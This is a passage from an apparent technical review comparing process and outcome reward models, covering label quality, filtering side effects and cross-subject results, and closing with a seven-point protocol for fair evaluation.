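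The source of the labels changed along with the subject. The mathematics labels came from people and the MMLU-Pro labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the PRM may have lost its lead because its labels were worse. To test this, the researchers randomly flipped labels in PRM800K and found that the direct PRM's accuracy was very sensitive to the flips. A judge's mistakes are less random than these flips, but the experiment makes label quality a plausible explanation.

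The versions that write an analysis also differed in the amount of data. The researchers kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels. An analysis for a PRM has to match on every step up to the first error, which is harder in a long solution. The filter left 94,156 examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and the PRM's examples came disproportionately from short solutions. Consensus filtering of rollout labels could have a similar side effect, so a paper that uses it should report solution lengths before and after filtering.

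Step labels keep some advantage for finding errors outside mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained two PRMs on solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, one on step labels and the other on whole-solution labels derived from those step labels. The PRM trained on step labels had an F1 score of 49.5, compared with 46.0 for the other. Both often flagged errors in correct solutions, passing only 36.4% and 33.1% of them, respectively.

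Neither study includes rollout value or progress, so they can't show how the three targets compare in other subjects. *VersaPRM* (2025) comes closer in design, since it uses the same 14 subjects to test PRMs trained on PRM800K and others trained on Math-Shepherd labels. But those PRMs were trained only on mathematics, and with 150 questions per subject, the standard error of a single score is up to 4 points.

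### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Label one set of solutions in every way under test, and use the same base model and, where the labels allow, the same loss. Calculate rollout value and progress from the same rollouts. Report the labelling cost and the number of labelled steps for each target.
2. Train each PRM several times with different random seeds. Lee and colleagues released five versions of each of their main models, which makes the variation visible.
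3. Choose cutoffs and other settings on problems outside the test set, with the same amount of tuning for every PRM.
4. Test both error detection and answer selection. Report the product, minimum and last-step rules for every PRM, and name in advance the rule that each target should use.
5. Give every PRM the same stored solutions to choose from, as Ding and colleagues did. Publish the result for each problem so that others can run a paired test.
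6. Use at least two policies of different strength and several sample counts, with majority voting and an ORM as baselines.
7. Report long, self-correcting solutions and other subjects separately, and state in advance whether a repaired mistake counts as an error.
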